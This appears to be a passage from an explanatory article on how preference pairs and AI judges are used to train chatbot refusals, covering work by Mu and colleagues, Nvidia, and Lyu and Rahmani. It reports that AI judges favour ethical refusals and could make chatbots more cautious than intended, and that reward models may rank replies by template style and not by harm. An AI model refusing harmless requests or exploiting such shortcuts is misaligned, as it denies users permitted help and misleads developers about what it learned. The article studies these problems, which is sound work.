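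AI judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than chatbot users do, and this bias could make a chatbot more cautious than its developer intended. Mu and colleagues warn that replacing people with AI judges may magnify the judges' biases, and suggest checking for bias and combining written rules with human data. Their judge was a model trained only to be helpful, which labelled disallowed content more precisely. Chatbots trained with larger judges refused fewer harmless requests.

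### Are built pairs too easy?

A careful refusal and a jailbroken reply are easy to tell apart, so a reward model could rank them correctly by recognizing the style of the templates, without learning what makes a reply harmful. Such pairs also provide no examples of harder distinctions, such as whether a vague tip is less harmful than a detailed one or an explained refusal is better than a curt one. Nvidia doesn't report testing for this. Using five models and several kinds of template should make shortcuts harder to learn, and Nvidia's other preference data may teach some of the finer distinctions.

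Lyu and Rahmani's training data are similarly narrow. Of their 465 pairs, 373 contained a helpful answer and an unjustified refusal, 90 contained a justified refusal and a harmful answer, and only two contained any other combination.

Developers can build harder pairs. Mu and colleagues included judgemental and nonsensical refusals alongside ideal refusals and disallowed content, so their weights had to reflect differences in quality as well as safety. With their largest judge, the combined reward ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one in fewer than 2 per cent of comparisons. But this error rate excludes comparisons between two flawed replies, so it shows that the rules can be used to pick out the best reply, but not that they can be used to rank the others correctly when the best reply is missing.
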